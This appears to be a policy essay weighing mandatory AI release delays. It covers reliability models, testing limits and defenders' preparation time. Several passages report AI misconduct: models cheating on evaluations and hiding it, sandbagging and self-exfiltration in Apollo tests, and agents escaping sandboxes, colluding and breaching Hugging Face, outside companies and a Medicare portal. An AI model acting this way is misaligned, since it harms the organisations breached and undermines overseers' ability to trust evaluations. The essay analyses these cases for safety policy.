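Here *a* is the number of faults that testers would expect to find if they tested forever, and *b* is the detection rate, as *Three-Stage Adjusted Regression Forecasting (TSARF) for Software Defect Prediction* (2024) defines them. Starting from *m* = 0, the solution is *m* = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)), which leaves

faults remaining = *a* × e^(−*bt*).

Assuming *b* is 0.03 a day, 66% of the faults remain after 14 days, 41% after 30, 26% after 45 and 7% after 90. Out of 100 faults, testers would find 59 in the first 30 days, 15 in the next 15, and 19 in the 45 days after that. Doubling the number of testers would roughly double *b*, which has the same effect as doubling the days, provided the testers don't duplicate each other's findings.

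At first sight, this strongly favours a longer wait. If every fault causes the same number of accidents and the developer fixes each fault as it turns up, extending the wait from 30 to 45 days cuts the remaining accident rate by 36%. In the earlier comparison, where people used a less safe older model during the wait, a cut of only 2.2% was enough to justify the same extension.

But the value of *b*, 0.03 a day, is a guess, and it is almost the most favourable one for extending testing from 30 days to 45. At that rate, the extra 15 days reduce the share of faults remaining by 15 percentage points. If testers work faster, at 0.1 a day, only 5% of the faults remain after 30 days, and the extra time removes another 4 points. If they work slower, at 0.01 a day, 74% remain after 30 days, and the extra time removes about 10 points.

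The shape of the curve is also an assumption. According to *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015), one premise of the reliability model is that engineers immediately look for the cause of each failure so they can remove it. A rule that barred changes to the AI system during the delay would break that premise. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the reliability model also assumes failure counts in separate stretches of testing are uncorrelated. That may not hold for red-teaming, where one discovery may quickly lead to several more.

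Other models give different answers. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes Ohba's S-shaped curve, in which testers find few faults at first. This curve might fit outside testers who spend their first week getting an unfamiliar model to run. With *b* still at 0.03, 77% of the faults would remain after 30 days and 61% after 45, so a 30-day limit would stop the testers when they were finding faults at close to their fastest rate. The same paper describes Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, in which each doubling of a long test adds about the same number of failures and the total never levels off.

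According to Littlewood and Strigini, no single model for predicting failures is right for every program, but engineers can fit several to the failures recorded so far and check which one best predicts the next ones. A developer could do this with the first few weeks of test results, which would give a regulator at least some reason to choose one length of delay over another.

These reliability models fit language models only loosely. They require *a* to be a fixed number, which suits a conventional program, whose separate mistakes engineers can count and correct. A language model's faults are tendencies, and training away one may alter others, so *a* is not fixed.

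### Rare faults

The Goel-Okumoto model treats all faults as equally easy to find. In 1984, Ed Adams of IBM published a study of the company's system software that suggested some are easier to find than others. According to Hatton, about 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that users saw. Hatton used the study as early evidence that software tends to fail repeatedly for the same reasons.

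Many other faults appeared very rarely. Littlewood says that more than 60% of the faults in Adams's data were "5000-year" bugs, each of which appeared on average once in 5,000 years of use. His 1993 paper with Strigini had put the share at about one third. On either figure, a very large number of faults were each very unlikely to appear in testing. A team running 100 machines for 30 days accumulates about eight years of use, which gives it about a one in 600 chance of finding any particular 5,000-year fault. Running them for 90 days raises the chance to about one in 200. If customers run 10,000 machines, each of these faults will appear about twice a year.

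Testers meet the frequent faults first, so after each repair the next fault is harder to find and finding it is less valuable. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

A small calculation shows how this affects the argument for a longer delay. Suppose a system has 100 faults, and testers find each of the 2 common ones at a rate of 0.3 a day and each of the 98 rare ones at a rate of 0.001 a day. Assume also that users encounter the faults in the same proportions as testers do, and that the developer fixes every fault the testers find.

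| Days of testing | Accident rate left if all faults are equal | Faults left in the mixed system | Accident rate left in the mixed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 66% | 97% | 15.1% |
| 21 | 53% | 96% | 13.9% |
| 30 | 41% | 95% | 13.6% |
| 45 | 26% | 94% | 13.4% |
| 90 | 7% | 90% | 12.8% |

In the mixed system, two weeks of testing prevents 85% of the accidents but leaves nearly all the faults in place. The next eleven weeks add very little. Extending the wait from 30 days to 45 lowers the accident rate by 1.6%, less than the 2.2% needed in the earlier comparison, so the longer wait would cause slightly more accidents than it prevented.

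Two weeks may not always be enough. A rare fault could do a billion dollars of damage, but the table counts all accidents equally. Red-teamers can also find rare faults much faster than ordinary use would reveal them. The mixed system's results suggest that a long delay spent repeating ordinary tests is mostly wasted, and that the later weeks should go to people looking for rare and severe failures.

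### How long outside testers have had

Testers had just days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model in 2025, compared with six months for GPT-4, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some evaluators had less than a week, and quoted a current tester who said the company should be more cautious.

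Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter. They complained that tests had become less thorough and that there was less time and fewer resources to reduce the risks found. That is decent evidence of haste, but it does not show how many faults another month would have caught.

Outside testers lack other resources besides time. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) reports that METR, a nonprofit research group, tested OpenAI's o1 model before release with far fewer resources than the amount described as conservative in METR's own example protocol. METR used two sets of tests, one of which covered 50 families of tasks related to autonomous research. Its reported margin of error accounted only for chance variation in which tasks of the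 same kind were drawn, so it did not cover kinds of work that METR never tested.

An outside tester had three weeks to test GPT-5. Suppose a tester gives an agent 2,000 long tasks in that time, and none ends in an accident. By the rule of three, the accident rate could still be as high as one in 667. If users gave the agent a million such tasks a day, there could be as many as 1,500 accidents a day. Long tasks resemble the work people now give agents much more closely than short conversations do, but testers can run far fewer of them.

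The June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol met a different obstacle, because its result depended on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) had access to the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's setup guide for outside assessors. It tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reported a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

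The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* says that METR recorded more cheating by this model than by any other publicly tested model and considered none of the resulting figures reliable. The model had exploited flaws in the test setup to find answers it was not supposed to see, and had then tried to hide what it had done. Running the same tasks for another month would have produced more cheating and the same argument about how to score it. A longer wait would have helped only if METR had used it to build tasks that were harder to cheat on. But the cheating was itself a useful discovery, and METR made it before release.

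The terms of access also affect what the public learns. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. An extra 15 days of testing under the same terms might find more faults without the public learning about them.

Testing can continue after the first release. OpenAI said it would keep testing GPT-5.6 during the limited preview for trusted partners. If a rule counts that preview as a release, the mandatory delay ends before this testing begins. If it doesn't, the time partners spend using the model in their everyday work can count towards the delay.

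### Faults that more time cannot reveal

All the calculations so far assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, but some models may not. A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave better, or appear less capable, in tests than it otherwise would.

Bova and colleagues describe tests by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo gave models a goal and then put them in situations where deception would help them achieve it. Some deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Others tried to copy their own weights elsewhere and often lied about it under repeated questioning. Some of this happened even when Apollo had not strongly pushed the models to stick to the goal. The experiments show that models can hide what they are able to do, but they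 provide little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary testing, because Apollo designed the situations to provoke deception.

A release delay finds fewer faults when the model recognises more of the tests. Suppose it recognises 90% of them and behaves perfectly in those. Then only 150,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in a 30-day test are informative, and a result with no failures is consistent with up to 2,000 failures a day instead of 200. Testers could in principle make up for this by testing for 300 days, but they would have to know that the model recognised 90% of the tests. If it recognises every test, no amount of extra time is enough.

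Test results can also mislead without any deception when test settings differ from real use, as with the office robot sent to a factory. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers cannot use test results from one environment to predict reliability in a different one. If 5% of real use happens in settings that no tester has recreated, then at 100 million uses a day, the clean run provides no evidence about five million of them.

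Both problems change the Goel-Okumoto formula in the same way. If a share *h* of the faults never appears in tests, then

share of faults remaining = *h* + (1 − *h*) × e^(−*bt*).

With *h* at 20% and *b* at 0.03, 53% of the faults remain after 30 days, 41% after 45 and 25% after 90. The share remaining never falls below 20%, however long the wait. Testers can't estimate *h* from their own results, because *h* is the share of faults that their testing doesn't reveal.

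Better tests can lower *h*. A developer can replay real tasks from an earlier product, as OpenAI did in its Codex simulation with GPT-6 Astra. Replayed tasks are harder to tell apart from real work because they came from it. But OpenAI's tasks came from its own staff using an earlier model, and people give a more capable model different jobs, so some faults will appear only once the public is using the system.

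Repairs can raise *h*. Bova and colleagues warn that training a model not to do something testers dislike may leave it with a similar dangerous capability that is harder to detect. During a release delay, the developer has a strong incentive to train against whatever the testers have just found, so testers probably need to hold back some tests and run them only after the last repair.

### When tests lag behind the model

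Capability tests measure what an AI system can do, such as break into a network, not how often it makes mistakes. Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such tests can fall behind as AI improves. It places dangers on a single scale of severity and sets how sensitive the tests are to danger at each level. A system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. This estimate can be too low but never too high, because the mathematical model leaves out false alarms.

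If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance of failing to notice that a system has passed a danger threshold is

e^(−*kd*),

where *d* is how far beyond the threshold the system really is. Testers are therefore most likely to miss a system that has only just crossed the line, and may catch the problem one or two generations later.

In the paper's illustration, AI systems move up a scale from 0 to 10 by one unit at each step, and the threshold is at 5. With the weaker of two sets of tests, evaluators notice the crossing 1.5 steps late on average and have a just under 10% chance of missing it altogether. Tests four times as sensitive cut the average lag to half a step. If evaluators have had no resources to build tests for anything above level 6, so that sensitivity there drops to 0.1, the weaker tests miss the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold lies beyond the point where good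 testing stops, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time.

These lags are measured in steps of AI progress, so they do not translate directly into days, but the formula can still show what a longer wait might do. Suppose the extra time lets evaluators double the sensitivity of their tests, *k*, and the new system is one unit past the threshold. If *k* rises from 0.5 to 1, the chance of missing the danger falls from 61% to 37%. If hardly any suitable tests exist, and *k* rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance falls from 90% to 82%. Repeating old tests does not raise *k*, because the paper assumes that an unchanged test keeps giving the same result.

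Evaluators therefore need time to build tests as well as run them, and they have to do much of the building before the system arrives. Bova and colleagues conclude that the later this work starts, the more it costs to get even a moderate chance of detecting danger. A government that spent the year before a release developing harder tests could probably learn more in a 30-day wait than one that started developing them on the first day of a 90-day wait.

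The paper contains an argument for a mandatory minimum wait. Competition encourages developers to keep evaluations short and predictable, and people working to a tight deadline are prone to dismiss an early warning as a false alarm. A fixed wait would relieve some of that pressure, since the developer would gain nothing by explaining the warning away in the first week. It is unknown how much this would help, because the authors chose their numbers for illustration and found it hard to work out how sensitive published tests by METR and Apollo were.

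## Time for others to prepare before release

People other than the developer can also use the time before a release to prepare. A bank can back up its records, a hospital can decide which files an AI agent may touch, and a software company can repair flaws that a new model would otherwise help attackers find. But people can prepare properly only if they know what the model can do, and for many tasks they need to use it to find out. A delay does little for them if they get neither information about the model nor access to it.

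Most of the evidence comes from software security. Anthropic has published counts of the flaws its models found and the patches that followed. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back from the public in April 2026, found many of these flaws.

### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

A flaw normally goes through four steps before a fix protects anyone.

1. A model finds a possible flaw in a program.
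2. A person checks that the flaw is real and tells the program's maintainers.
3. The maintainers write a patch and release it.
4. Users install the patch.

The industry usually publishes a flaw's details 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. If the maintainers patch a flaw on day 60, the details become public on about day 105, so even a 90-day release delay could end before users have had the usual 45 days to install the patch.

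Anthropic's public dashboard covers open-source software. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such software, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

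The firms had checked only 17% of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says this human checking limits the pace of the whole process. Of the 6,009 confirmed flaws, 1,862 had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an outside check.

Patching is slow too. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only the flaws already patched by then, 75 of the 530 serious ones reported, so it probably understates how long patching takes. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they couldn't keep up.

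*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists a total of 1,596 reports and 97 patches as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers released about three patches a day. The table below applies those rates to the waits proposed in Washington.

| Length of wait | Flaws reported | Flaws patched | Added to the backlog |
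|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 447 | 68 | 379 |
| 30 days | 639 | 97 | 542 |
| 45 days | 958 | 146 | 812 |
| 90 days | 1,916 | 292 | 1,624 |

At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the reported flaws still open in November, even if no new reports arrived. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. Still, a longer delay would not help much unless more people were available to check reports and write patches.

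Companies can repair their own code much faster, without waiting for volunteers at another project. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

Anthropic's figures stop at the release of a patch, but users may not install it. Plex, which makes media-server software, patched four flaws in early August. On 20 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added them to its list of flaws that attackers were using, according to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). Users who still hadn't updated by then had left the patch uninstalled for more than ten weeks, longer than the average patching time Anthropic reports.

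Attackers can also study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* describes a test in which the AI model Mythos Preview built eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 18 recent Firefox patches without human help. As such models spread, users will have less time to install each patch before attackers can use the flaw.

### What Project Glasswing did with the time

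Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing and its Mythos Preview model on 7 April. The company claimed that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. About 50 organisations received access to the model for defensive work, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

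On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic was not yet ready to release models as capable as the project's to everyone, because it thought no developer had strong enough safeguards. It planned to let many more organisations use them for specific defensive tasks through a verification programme. By 12 June, people outside the company were using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a Commerce Department order then took both offline. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

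Anthropic's May update came 45 days after the project began, so it gives some idea of what defenders could do during the wait proposed in Senator Warner's September bill. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two Firefox versions before. Anthropic gave no total for patches to partners' software, so it is unclear how many of the 10,000 flaws were fixed.

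Outside tests support the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the model took over an entire simulated company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had managed. But the network had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out.

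The figures for flaws and repairs are less well supported. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the headline figures on Anthropic's dashboard with its detailed ledger nearly five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, but he used Anthropic's own published records and considers AI tools very useful for finding bugs.

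In June, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details, because attackers could use them before users are safe. But this prevents outsiders from checking the benefits of a head start until it is nearly over.

### The clearinghouse and the PHP flaws

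The US executive order of June 2026 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate this kind of work. The Treasury secretary leads it, and AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm those found, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The deadline for forming it was 30 days from 2 June, according to PolicyRisk's *White House Moves to Fast-Track and Shield U.S. AI Development*. The order also aims to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

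Coordination could prevent some wasted work. Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had already patched before Anthropic reported them. A clearinghouse could catch such reports earlier and put the most urgent reports first, but it would not by itself give volunteers more time to write patches.

A single software repair can take a lot of coordination. In August, two security firms, Wiz and Calif, separately found two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs around 70% of websites, with help from frontier models. Lee's *PHP vulnerabilities* recounts that the PHP team worked on a patch in private and that large infrastructure companies received early notice. Details leaked, and the patch came out on 21 October, a day ahead of schedule. Amazon had recorded the first attempted attack four days before the release.

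Lee considers the episode a victory for defenders. Hacktron reports that attackers took control of 24 firewalls, although Wiz had not seen a complete attack succeed in its own data. Sundararajan, in *Black October*, is more worried, because volunteers did much of the patching and the official patch did not cover older versions of PHP. Even with well-funded companies helping, the patch came at least seven weeks after discovery, so a 45-day wait starting at discovery would have ended before the patch was ready.

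### Adaptation buffers and when they end

In 2025, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed the term "adaptation buffer" for this preparation time. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes it as the period between the first demonstration of an AI capability and the point when many people can access it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this period well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

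The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* supports part of her case. Controls on nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although they could focus on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. By contrast, anyone who has a model's weights can copy them like any other file.

Policy researchers use "differential access" for giving defenders a capability before attackers have it. The head start this provides is

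head start = date attackers get the capability − date defenders get it.

Attackers may get a model's capabilities when its developer releases it, or earlier if another developer releases a similar model. Delaying release lengthens defenders' head start only if they have access to the model during the wait and no similar model is released first.

Glasswing had been running for only 16 days when a rival model appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI's tests put it at a similar level to Mythos. This did not necessarily end the partners' head start, because OpenAI runs the model on its own servers and can block requests or ban users. But in May, Anthropic thought no company's safeguards were strong enough to stop serious misuse of such models.

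Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, set a firmer limit on the time others have to prepare, because users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on its general index of capabilities. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On short, specific tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it was nearly seven months behind, but AISI had fewer of those tests and considers them weaker evidence.

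The gap may be wider than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, so a four-month gap would really be nearly eight. Models also differ more on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained well behind US models at exploiting flaws.

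These estimates can be roughly checked against a later model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On 14 August, the company announced that it would hold back the model's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert considers GLM-5.3 the first open-weight model to reach Mythos Preview's level. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the weights came out around 28 August, 143 days after Glasswing began. Around then, Anthropic's dashboard listed 26,153 possible flaws, of which maintainers had patched 421, or 1.6%.

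All the delays proposed in Washington are shorter than 143 days, so for a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview, a delay of 30 or 90 days could give defenders useful time before an open-weight model caught up. If attackers can already get a similar model elsewhere, the same delay gives defenders almost no extra time.

Lambert doubts that the buffer prevented a disaster. A little over a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had been open-weight in April, since there was little public evidence of new harm. After October's serious flaws he stood by most of this, but nervously, and wished he had been clearer about what "fine" meant. The lack of a disaster could mean that five months of repairs worked, that the danger was smaller than people feared, or that attackers were slow to start.

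Defenders also have to prepare again for each stronger model. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated network with much stronger defences in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists reasons for caution, including disabled safeguards, no human security team and a network fault that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

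### When a delay keeps defenders waiting

Giving a model to selected partners is a release, so a strict release delay would postpone a project like Glasswing. Under the earlier assumption about when Anthropic finalized Mythos Preview, a 30-day delay starting then would have moved the partners' access from 7 April to 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The rule might also have delayed GPT-5.5, but a US law would not have delayed GLM-5.3, so defenders would have lost 16 of their 143 days.

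Under both the June order and Warner's bills, the government would get the model first, and software maintainers would benefit from the delay only if officials passed on what they found. A delay meant to help defenders would have to exempt them or give them access from the first day.

### Who gets the head start

Early access also favours the firms that receive it. Many of Glasswing's first partners were among the world's largest companies, and Anthropic offered them credits toward their use of the model. A small software company competing with one of them had to find the flaws in its own software with weaker tools. It also had no say in which partners Anthropic chose.

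Anthropic replies that these partners protect many other people. Fixing a flaw in a widely used operating system helps everyone who runs it. For most of the organisations added in June, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It has also released some of its tools more widely. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, accepted the need for restrictions on the day the project began.

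The reply is stronger for shared software than for other software. A hospital with unusual software of its own gains little from a safer web browser. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the best available security tools, so 200 partners are at most about one in a thousand of them. A government that made such a programme compulsory could answer some of the complaint about fairness by publishing the criteria for choosing partners and reserving places for small organisations.

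### Fewer attacks, and perhaps fewer accidents

This kind of preparation mainly reduces misuse, because patches make it harder for people to break into systems on purpose. The main exception is an AI agent that breaks into a system without anyone asking it to, as OpenAI's did in July. A patched server can stop such an agent just as it can stop a criminal. Detailed logs also help staff see what the agent did and undo some of it.

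*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a response to unintended harm as well as misuse. An organisation that expects a more capable agent can limit its permissions, keep backups and train staff to check its work. If organisations responsible for a tenth of all use do this during a wait and halve their own accidents, the overall accident rate falls by 5%. This is more than the 2.2% reduction calculated earlier as the minimum to justify a 45-day wait over a 30-day one. But it supports the longer wait only if the extra 15 days led to these changes, and not if the organisations would have prepared within the first 30 days or waited until the agent deleted something.

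## Accidents that happen before release

In 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing their AI agents, the agents broke into the systems of at least five outside organisations. A release delay would not have prevented any of these break-ins, because training, testing and internal use can continue during the delay.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to break in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet. They then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

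The agents ran on two models. One was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release delay would not have applied to it. It caused most of the damage. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, ran without its usual safeguards. OpenAI had begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6 about two weeks earlier. A mandatory delay could have postponed that preview, but OpenAI was running the agents itself and could have run the same test during the delay.

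In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data. Agents also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

The first warning signs appeared during training. In mid-May, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Later that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the service that the agents had been misusing and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet within a day or so.

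About six and a half weeks passed between the internal team's discovery and the breach, slightly longer than the wait in Senator Warner's September bill. OpenAI had enough time to act on what the team had seen, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

The test also encouraged the agents to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into another company did not improve the agents' scores. Removing the apparently impossible tasks might have done more to prevent this than extra weeks of testing.

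Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for the outside inquiry described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents involved at about 1,200. The agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat on every task, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

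OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

### Three organisations breached in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm providing the test environment, had left the connection open.

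Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. It attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after it had identified the system as real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials taken from it to get further into that company. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it determined that the target was real.

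Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 were already public when these tests took place. A release delay would not have stopped the tests in either case, because it allows testing before release and would already have ended if the models were public.

These figures give an accident rate of about 43 per million (six runs in 141,006), a rare case in which the rate can be calculated from real data. But Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it applies to public models and told the models to break into something, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. The company says the public safeguards would have blocked this behaviour.

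In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, but it wrote in a later assessment that its pre-release checks had not warned it that "misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Running the old checks for another month would probably not have helped much, because they did not include this situation.

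Outside testing can cause accidents too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose. AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported that Irregular had mistakenly connected OpenAI's agents to the internet. An access window for outside testers therefore increases the number of places where somebody has to contain the model.

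### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was internal and lacked the safeguards usual in public models, citing documents tabled in parliament. The agent had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency.

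Reports differ on the stage of development at which the incident happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes an internal evaluation of the model's abilities, while BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* describes a training exercise. A release delay would not have stopped OpenAI from doing either.

The direct harm appears to have been small. OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. But it didn't discover the breach until 11 August, and didn't report it until 10 September, in an email to a public inbox. Australia then set up a taskforce and began a forensic investigation.

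The table shows how long each developer took to discover what had happened. For Hugging Face, this is the time from the main breach to the day OpenAI linked the breach to its agents.

| Accident | When it happened | When the developer found it | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August | 54 |
| Earliest Anthropic breach | April | 24 July | At least 85 |

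A 45-day wait starting on the day of the Medicare breach would have ended on 2 August, nine days before OpenAI learned of it, so OpenAI could have released the model on time without knowing about the breach. In the earliest Anthropic case, even a 90-day wait might have ended too soon. These accidents came to light after alerts or deliberate reviews, so requiring developers only to wait won't reliably uncover them.

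There are probably other cases. METR documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers examine the most serious ones.

### More time inside the company

Stix and colleagues argued in their 2025 report for Apollo Research that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and that this stage is largely ungoverned. A longer release delay extends this stage. Staff may use the model every day while the public knows nothing about it, and regulators will know little unless the rule gives them access. Warner's bills would give them access, but only to models headed for release, so the government might never have seen the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

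If a delay leads to more testing, it can also lead to more accidents during testing. After the July breach, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure while taking ExploitGym. Giving the model the instructions and software setup used in ChatGPT could make these attacks more than 100 times less common.

The invented system from earlier causes two accidents per million public uses, or one a day. If that ratio applies and tests without safeguards are 100 times as risky, they cause 200 accidents per million runs, so 5,000 runs a day are enough to cause one accident a day. A 30-day delay that added this much testing would cause 30 accidents inside the company, as many as it prevented in public use in the first year. But OpenAI's ratio comes from a single hacking test, and most tests are likely to be much less dangerous. A developer might also do no extra testing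 during the wait.

The main argument for internal use is that it exposes fewer people and can reveal faults before customers encounter them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. The staff saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused their access and used the failures to build new tests and safeguards.

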